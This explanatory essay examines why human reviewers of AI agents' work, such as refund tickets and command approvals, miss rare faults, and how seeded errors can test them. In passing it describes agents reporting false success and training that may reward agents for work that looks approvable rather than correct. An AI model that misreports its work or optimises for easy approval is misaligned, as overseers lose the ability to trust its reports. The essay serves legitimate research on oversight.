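About one in 33 of the shop's claimed refunds is false. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which making targets rarer alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The effect matters in medicine because targets are very rare there. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women for breast screening in North America, whereas a typical laboratory search has a target in half the trials.

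Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Suppose each ticket leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, expressed as a number. For correct refunds the number varies around 0, and for faulty ones it varies around a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"), with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A larger d′ means that the reviewer is better at telling the two apart. The reviewer overrides every ticket whose number exceeds a threshold t, so

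catch rate = P(Z > t − d′)

false override rate = P(Z > t)

where Z follows the standard bell curve. Caruso and colleagues report that rarity mainly raises the threshold and leaves d′ about the same. Searchers can still tell targets from other items, but they demand more evidence before they report one.

Raising the threshold is exactly what a reviewer should do to make as few mistakes as possible. If a share p of tickets is faulty, the threshold that minimises the total number of mistakes is

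t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives t = 1 when half the tickets are faulty and t = 2.7 for the shop, where 300 of 9,800 refunds are faulty.

| Threshold | Catch rate | Faulty refunds missed | Correct refunds overridden | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 48 | 1,507 | 1,555 |
| 2.7 | 23% | 230 | 30 | 260 |

The stricter threshold cuts the reviewer's mistakes by more than 80% but leaves 230 customers unpaid. It is still the better of the two unless missing a faulty refund costs more than about eight times as much as overriding a correct one. If it costs 20 times as much, the best threshold is about 1.2, at which the reviewer catches 78% of faulty refunds but also overrides about 1,040 correct ones.

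Caruso and colleagues also describe a leading model of visual search in which a second threshold determines how long a person searches before concluding there is nothing to find. For a refund reviewer, this threshold might be the number of records they open before approving.

Laboratory figures may overstate how much the rarity of targets affects reviewers, because feedback seems to strengthen the effect. When experimenters tell people after every answer whether they were right, people mostly hear that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues describe recent studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became more cautious about reporting rare targets only if they received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even began to count milder cases as targets when real ones became scarce. Refund reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was right, but they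 may take the absence of complaints as confirmation, which would have much the same effect as feedback.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, attributing missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. The researchers tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Both explanations could be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. Telling reviewers that misses have serious consequences might lower a threshold that is too strict, but it would do little to help a reviewer whose mind is wandering.

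### Long sessions and competing work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms had to spot unlikely faults, which raised the question of who would notice a broken alarm. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

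A person who reviews refunds or approves commands makes a decision every few seconds or minutes, so the half-hour limit may not apply to them. But they often have other work to do at the same time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the effect of other work in a flight simulation. During four 30-minute sessions, 40 participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

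For some participants, the routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so a predictable record may be enough to make people check less, even if the record is bad.

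When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This suggests that participants in the main experiment had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it more, rather than simply growing tired of watching. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while working on something else is in a similar position, and a dedicated reviewer might do better.

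### Trust earned by past success

An automated aid can improve a person's results overall while making them worse at catching the aid's own mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events. Students without the aid missed about 3% of those six, while students with it missed between 35% and 41%, depending on which of the report's figures one uses. Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

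The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Skitka had told the students that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, yet on average they followed 3.9 of the six. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Similarly, a refund reviewer may believe that the agent makes mistakes and still approve its work as if it made none.

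*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One described checking an AI system's work at first, then handing the task over once it was clear that the system did a good job. Another, who had received a citation to an article that didn't exist, said the discovery "snapped me out of it".

### Whether a second person helps

Experiments on adding a second reviewer have been discouraging. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people flying alone to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

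Skitka's NASA report details what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 pairs and 48 individuals. On average, participants missed 1.9 of six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of six wrong instructions. Neither telling them that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" beside it made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 with ordinary training to 2.6, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since participants given the explanation still followed some wrong instructions.

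*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets in pictures. Having two people search together or forcing people to answer more slowly did not improve detection. Only inserting short runs in which targets were common and people received feedback improved it, and this also produced more false alarms.

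One possible reason is that each person relies on the other. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The co-pilots in Skitka's crews also had arithmetic problems to solve, which divided their attention.

None of these experiments tested two reviewers who work separately and can't see each other's verdicts. If each caught 20% of faulty refunds and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same refunds, as they would if both read only the agent's closing message.

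### Habit and the 1,053 testers

Reviewers can get into the habit of approving with hardly any thought. Similarly, in visual-search experiments where the right answer is nearly always "nothing there", people can give that answer before they have finished judging, and some catch the mistake if they get a chance to change it. Reviewers of a coding agent rarely get that chance, because the command runs as soon as they approve it.

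Anthropic published the largest experiment on this problem in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

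The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to calculate the full breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

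The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Using their review as a backup to the classifier would have increased the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue and growing habit could each explain the drop, and the experiment can't separate them because testers who had seen more prompts had also worked longer. The drop may also partly reflect differences between testers. Unless Anthropic assigned the position of the dangerous command at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start.

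Even early in a session, though, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Long sessions had little to do with those misses. Many testers may have picked up the habit of approving commands without reading the prompts in earlier work, or may never have thought the prompts needed reading.

#### How far the result carries over

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether people would behave the same way in their ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and they might have read the prompts more carefully if their own files had been at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, which would make the 13.6% too high.

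Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how catch rates vary from person to person. Perhaps everyone had about a 14% chance of noticing it, or perhaps one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none. An employer would handle these cases differently, because in the second it could give the reviewing to the careful people.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% is hard to judge without knowing how many safe commands the tested classifier would have blocked.

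Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and testing it on commands close to those it was designed to stop would make it look better. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that a fairer selection would probably narrow it but not reverse it. An independent repeat with developers working on their own code would be much stronger evidence.

### Plausible output that passes its checks

The testers had to judge one command in the middle of other work, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues gave people a better chance to find the agent's mistakes. In an experiment they reported in October 2026, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which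 means it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The silent-defect tasks produced 71 usable results, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). They did some checking of their own in nearly all 71, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

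| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked for a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people did only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Almost all these people would appear diligent in a log that recorded only whether a reviewer had run any tests.

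Participants' confidence also didn't indicate whether they had fixed a defect. Of the 43 defects they failed to fix, 34 (79%) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they didn't. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had done, but their confidence was almost as high in the second round.

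Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others, so the ratings were not useful for comparing people.

Participants improved between rounds, from fixing 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) to fixing 18 of 35 (51%). They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Learning that they had approved faulty work may have caused the improvement, though practice with the tasks could also explain it. One participant reported suspecting a trap after seeing the first results. Someone doing ordinary work would have less reason to suspect one.

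#### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether an obvious failure makes people more careful on the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If this pattern is real, a single correct result is enough to make people less careful again.

The evidence for it is thin. The 11 results came from only six people, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046) in the researchers' main test. The 9% figure is also surprisingly low. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so if the effect of the failure had merely worn off, we would expect a return to about that rate. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, from 8% of defects fixed in one to 75% in another. The difference between the two groups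 remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this, but they call the finding suggestive.

#### Fluent explanations

Some reviewers may check less because the agent explains its work so well. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. They also cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The LLM judges in Advani's study of false success seemed to make a similar mistake when they relied on confident closing messages.

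The confident tone of the messages is a plausible reason for some of the misses in both recent experiments, but neither tested it directly. To test it, researchers would have to show reviewers the same faulty work and vary only how confident the accompanying message sounded.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training will reward agents for work that is easy to approve. This could happen without developers intending it, whenever approval isn't a reliable sign of correctness.

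### Time pressure

People cite time pressure as a reason for checking less. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to accepting lower quality when rushed. Another said a busy person might not notice that they had stopped thinking about the output.

In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also went without typing for more of the time on tasks where they dealt with it, 62% compared with 43%, which could mean they were reading or thinking. But these figures don't show that more time leads to better detection, because fixing a defect after finding it also takes time.

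This experiment didn't assign deadlines at random, so it can't settle whether more time helps reviewers. The closest evidence comes from studies of visual search, and their results conflict. Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, but Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which a forced delay made people less reluctant to report rare targets. Extra time probably helps only if reviewers spend it on a check that could reveal the fault. For example, a refund reviewer can't find out whether the customer received the money by rereading the agent's message.

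### Loss of skill

All the causes so far can affect a reviewer who knows the job well, but Bainbridge argued that automation also erodes the knowledge a supervisor needs. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely apply. They also need practice and feedback to acquire that knowledge, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that plants were relying on skills the next generation of supervisors would never develop.

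A supervisor needs general skill and recent knowledge of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system can't prepare this way, and is probably taking over because something unusual has gone wrong. A developer who opens a large change that an agent wrote overnight has a similar disadvantage, since they didn't see the decisions that led to it.

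Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because operators rarely get to practise.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reviewers need expertise, critical judgement and an understanding of what the agent is doing, and that people keep these abilities by gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems themselves. An agent takes over much of that work and leaves people to approve the results. As the agent improves, people get less practice, so they are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where they matter most.

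Some direct evidence supports the premise that skill matters. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend was statistically significant. Knowing Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

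There is less evidence that supervising agents causes this skill to decline. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on deskilling and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, along with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* described their coding skills as "getting rusty". If the argument is right, a given reviewer should catch fewer faults after months of supervising an agent, but none of this evidence shows that. To test it, an organization would have to measure reviewers' catch rates repeatedly and compare them with those of similar colleagues who still did the work by hand.

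The slogan also does not distinguish between two possible causes. Reviewing might itself damage judgement, or people might lose skill because reviewing has replaced the work that maintained it. Most of the argument supports the second explanation. If it is correct, a refund reviewer who still handles some cases from start to finish could stay competent, however many agent tickets they also review.

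Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiments give each side some support. Participants in the programming study improved after they saw their mistakes, so people can learn to supervise an agent better, though reviewers who never find out what they missed have little to learn from. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency and that experts are susceptible too.

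### When checking less makes sense

Checking less can be a sensible use of time. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked important work more carefully and let low-stakes work through. One participant in the programming experiment said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

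Wolfe describes a rule from research on how animals forage, under which a berry picker should leave a bush when its yield falls below the average for the field. The picker leaves some berries behind but collects more overall. A radiologist who applied this rule might abandon a scan too early and miss a tumour, which matters far more than leaving a berry behind.

For the shop, a check is worth making if

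p × c × L > cost of the check

where p is the chance that the refund is faulty, c is the chance that the reviewer would catch the fault, and L is the loss that catching it would prevent. Suppose a careful ten-minute check costs $5 of staff time and catches 90% of faults. With 3.1% of claimed refunds faulty, the check pays for itself only if a caught fault saves at least about $180. If the loss is just the $80 refund, checking every ticket this carefully costs more than it saves. The result changes if an unpaid customer also stops buying from the shop.

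A check can be worthwhile even if it rarely finds a problem. If one command in 10,000 would cause $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10 per command, which would pay for several minutes of careful reading if the reader could reliably recognise the danger.

This defence holds only if reviewers know how common and how serious the faults are. A reviewer who misses most faults will underestimate how common they are and see even less reason to check. Confidence doesn't correct this error, as the programming experiment showed. The reviewer's incentives can also differ from the shop's, for instance if the reviewer has a daily quota of tickets and never hears from the customers who weren't paid.

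Checking less also causes trouble when the rest of the organization doesn't know about it. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each of the 9,800 claimed refunds reviews for about 14 hours a month. Checking them all carefully would take about 1,630 hours, but the approval log would look much the same either way. A manager who believed the reviewer had checked every refund carefully might see no need for any other safeguard.

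## Testing whether reviewers still scrutinise the work

The shop can test its reviewers directly with seeded errors, tickets whose faults it already knows.

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check for it. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that overseers have heard of automation bias and have a stop button. An empirical test has overseers monitor the system for a set time and counts the faulty outputs they detect. The checklist is cheap but can pass oversight that doesn't work. The empirical test measures whether oversight works, but it takes expertise and money, and the result may not apply in another workplace. Seeding is a fairly cheap empirical test because it uses the reviewers' ordinary queue.

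### Planting a fault in the queue

The best faults to plant are copies of real ones that an audit or a customer has exposed, since people who invent faults tend to invent the kind they know how to find. The set should include refunds that the agent never issued as well as visible mistakes such as a wrong amount. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not share this weakness, but a missing refund is also an omission, and testing reviewers only on wrong amounts could make them look more careful than they are.

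Someone other than the author should confirm that each fault is real and matters. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot flaws in machine-learning experiments, has a good procedure for this. Human reviewers saw the original design beside the altered one and chose the sounder of the two. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then rated it valid, ambiguous or invalid. The shop could do the same with a correct and a faulty version of each ticket.

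A seeded ticket has to arrive like any other, at a random time and with an ordinary order number. The records behind it must also match the planted error. If the ticket falsely lists an $80 refund, a reviewer who opens the payment record should find the order but no refund.

The seeded ticket must do no harm if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The shop can give the ticket an invented customer and a dummy payment record, block it from triggering payments or messages, and keep it out of the accounts. Staff can use a separate list of seeded tickets to confirm each evening that none is left in the live records.

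The software then logs the reviewer's verdict and which records they opened. The shop should decide beforehand whether an override for the wrong reason counts as catching the error, for example when a reviewer rejects the ticket because the agent sounded rude, without noticing the missing refund.

Afterward, the shop tells the reviewer that the ticket was a test and what was wrong with it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, recommend giving this feedback immediately, especially after a miss. In their experiments, planted targets improved detection even without feedback, but feedback seemed to help with the kinds of target they planted less often.

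#### Testing the reviewer or the whole system

Where a company plants a test flaw determines what the test measures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of a company's agent activity and reporting the share that neither AI monitors nor people identify. That figure describes the whole system. If monitors flag 70% of the planted flaws and people confirm half of those, the system misses 65%, but the company can't tell from that total alone whether to fix the monitors or the human review.

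It could also reveal almost nothing about the reviewers, because a seed that the monitors miss would almost never reach a person. The paper estimates that people review roughly 50 of the 50 to 100 million transcripts produced each week, or about one in every one to two million. To test the reviewers, a company has to put seeds directly into their queue. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, nobody has published such a test of the people who work behind AI monitors.

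### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have run a test like this for many years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how airports test baggage screeners. They insert images of threats into the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. In the European Union, screeners who find too few projected threats must take extra training.

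The study covers nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected real ability by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through in their baggage. The scores did identify better screeners, but only roughly. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the covert item, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85%, compared with the average of 79%.

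They also overstate how many real threats a screener would find, because the projected threats were easier to detect than the smuggled ones. This may be partly because many projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% of the images were rated unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The unrealistic share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags.

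How artificial the threats look may matter less than one would expect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that correcting the alignment would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Their estimate leaves out implausible hiding places, which may explain more of the gap.

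Scores can also rise because reviewers recognise the test items. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average detection rate climbed over the four years, and they could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. They recommend replacing the easy pictures when the average approaches 90%. If a shop reuses the same 20 faulty tickets, its reviewers will come to recognise them much sooner.

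Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted projection compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said the work became more engaging. They add that performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders have little data with which to check these findings.

### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose the shop plants 50 seeds in a month, ten for each of five reviewers, and they catch 10. The estimated catch rate is 10 / 50 = 20%. For an observed share p̂ from n seeds, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

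[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

which comes to about 11% to 33%. This is wide, but it rules out a team that catches half of such faults. It also takes only about eight hours of reviewing. The audit of overrides and approvals described earlier took 93 hours to reach similar precision, though it measured real faults and needed no fake tickets.

Detecting a decline takes more seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a catch rate of p₁ to one of p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs this many seeds in each period:

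n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 79 seeds before and 79 after. The whole team reviews that many in just over three months, but a single reviewer who sees ten seeds a month needs 16 months. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 290 seeds in each period.

One reviewer's scores vary from month to month mostly by luck. A reviewer with a steady catch rate of 80% will catch six or fewer of ten seeded errors in about 12% of months. In a team of five such reviewers, at least one will score that low in nearly half of all months, so a manager who retrained the worst scorer each time would often be retraining somebody at random.

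The airport data support this. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, with the rest due to chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and that took 214 threats on average. Making a test k times as long changes its reliability from r to

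kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, a test with ten threats would have a reliability of about 0.19. Refund reviewers may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, in which case fewer seeds would be enough. But 214 seeds would take almost two years at ten a month, and a reviewer's habits could easily change in that time.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seed. Hofer and Schwaninger note that many airport security applications measure only the share of threats found, although measures from signal detection theory have become more popular.

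This theory, familiar from the discussion of rare faults, separates a reviewer's ability to tell faulty tickets from correct ones (*sensitivity*, d′) from how much evidence they require before they override (the *criterion*, c). The shop can calculate both from the catch rate and the false override rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

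Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(80%) = 0.84. A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to override.

Suppose two reviewers each handle a month's 9,800 claimed refunds, 300 of them faulty, and each overrides 335.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Faulty refunds caught | 240 (80%) | 60 (20%) |
| Correct refunds overridden | 95 (1.0%) | 275 (2.9%) |
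| Sensitivity d′ | 0.84 + 2.33 = 3.2 | −0.84 + 1.90 = 1.1 |
| Criterion c | 0.74 | 1.37 |

These two reviewers look the same in the override log, but they need different treatment from their manager. Telling B to be stricter would be a mistake, because with a sensitivity of 1.1, B could catch 80% of the faults only by also overriding about 42% of the correct refunds, or nearly 4,000. B needs better evidence on the screen or more training. By contrast, a third reviewer with A's sensitivity who also caught only 20% of the faults would override fewer than one correct refund a month, and could safely be told to reject more.

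Seeds measure only the catch rate. To measure the false override rate, the shop has to either audit a sample of overrides or plant tickets it knows to be correct. Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ for their screeners because the system didn't separate false alarms from bags rejected for other reasons, such as oversized liquids.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer gives every ticket the same attention, which a complacent reviewer doesn't do. If A opened only one ticket in four and approved the rest unread, A's catch rate would fall to 20% and the false override rate to 0.25%. The formula would then give a d′ of 2.0, which looks like a loss of ability even though A would still judge the opened tickets as well as before. A log of which tickets A opened would help distinguish unread approvals from a loss of ability.

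#### Applying the theory to oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who must notice inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. They describe effective oversight as reliably detecting errors and then intervening effectively. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that builds on this work, describes overseers as searching for cues that something is wrong and examines whether they can detect the relevant ones. A refund reviewer who sees only the agent's closing message has no such cue, so their sensitivity (d′) to missing refunds will be close to zero.

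This method is harder to apply to unfairness, because calculating a catch rate requires knowing which outputs are faulty. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Refunds that the shop's auditors dispute make poor seeds for the same reason.

### Blind second review, and judging before the agent's answer appears

In a blind second review, another reviewer judges the same ticket without seeing the first verdict. The method uses only real tickets, with no invented faults. The AI Act requires something similar for certain biometric identifications, which at least two competent people must verify separately before anyone acts on them.

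Estimating a reviewer's catch rate by having a second person check the same work can give too high a figure, because both may miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers separately check 1,960 claimed refunds, a fifth of the month's total, and 60 of them are faulty. Each reviewer catches 30, and 25 of these are the same tickets. The first reviewer caught 25 of the 30 faults that the second found, so the first reviewer's catch rate appears to be 25 / 30 = 83%, but the true rate is 30 / 60 = 50%. The reviewers overlap so heavily because 24 of the faults leave no trace in anything that either of them looks at.

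*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier evidence that a second searcher tends to miss the same targets as the first. Becker and colleagues say the evidence on double reading is mixed and that it may be too expensive in practice. In the example, double reading takes about 327 extra hours.

Another option is to have the reviewer reach a verdict before seeing the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and recommend it because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. The refund reviewer would see the customer's request and the payment record, write down whether the customer has been paid, and only then read the agent's message.

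Recording the reviewer's verdict both before and after they read the agent's message can separate two failures of review that look the same in the approval log. Suppose the shop hides 40 seeds among 160 ordinary tickets and records both verdicts for all 200. The reviewer's first verdict is right on 30 of the 40 seeds, but after reading the agent's confident message, the reviewer changes six of those to "approve". The final catch rate is 24 / 40 = 60%. Ten of the misses came from failing to find the fault, and six came from automation bias, where the reviewer gave way to the agent.

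Because the procedure forces reviewers to look, it shows what they can do when they check but can't measure complacency. Ordinary seeding shows what reviewers normally do.

| Method | Reviewing time in these examples | Most useful for | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | About 8 hours for 50 tickets, plus preparation | Catch rate under ordinary conditions | Seeds may be easier than real faults |
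| Blind second review | About 327 hours for 1,960 tickets | Disagreement on real work | Overstates the catch rate when reviewers share blind spots |
| Verdict before the agent's answer | About 33 hours for 200 tickets | Measuring automation bias | Hides complacency by forcing a check |

### Review time, opened records and other indirect signs

Software can log how long a reviewer spends on each ticket, what they open and whether they change anything. These measures take almost no effort to collect and cover every ticket, but they are useful only if they correlate with catching faults.

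| Sign | Evidence that it tracks caught faults | How a reviewer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Mixed | Leave the ticket open |
| Evidence opened | Plausible but largely untested | Open the record without reading it |
| Tests run | Weak, unless the test could expose the fault | Rerun an example that always passes |
| Edits | None in the studies discussed here | Change a word |
| Stated confidence | Poor | Enter any number |

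Review time has the most evidence, but that evidence conflicts. In three of their four experiments, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets made people better at finding targets and slower to conclude that nothing was there. In the other experiment, which tracked eye movements, people found more targets without taking longer or inspecting more items, because they had become better at choosing where to look. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also linked longer work to fixed defects, but fixing defects itself takes time.

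A better interface can also change reviewers' speed and confidence without changing their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager would have been wrong to infer carelessness from their speed or skill from their confidence.

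There is better evidence that time on shift affects detection. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study that used data on how well working screeners detected planted threats. When the workload was high, detection began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on.

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for patterns instead of single values. Reviewers could be paying less attention if their review times shrink while approval rates stay constant, or if they don't take longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that such patterns predict missed faults in AI agents' work.

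The shop can use its seeds to test whether a sign of careful review is reliable. Suppose reviewers opened the payment record for 30 of the 50 seeds and caught 24 of those (80%), but caught only 2 of the other 20 (10%). Opening the record would then be a good sign, and the shop could track it across all 9,800 tickets. But once reviewers learn that the manager counts opened records, some will open them out of habit. The share of opened records would rise while the catch rate on those tickets fell, so the shop has to keep seeding to find out whether the sign still works.

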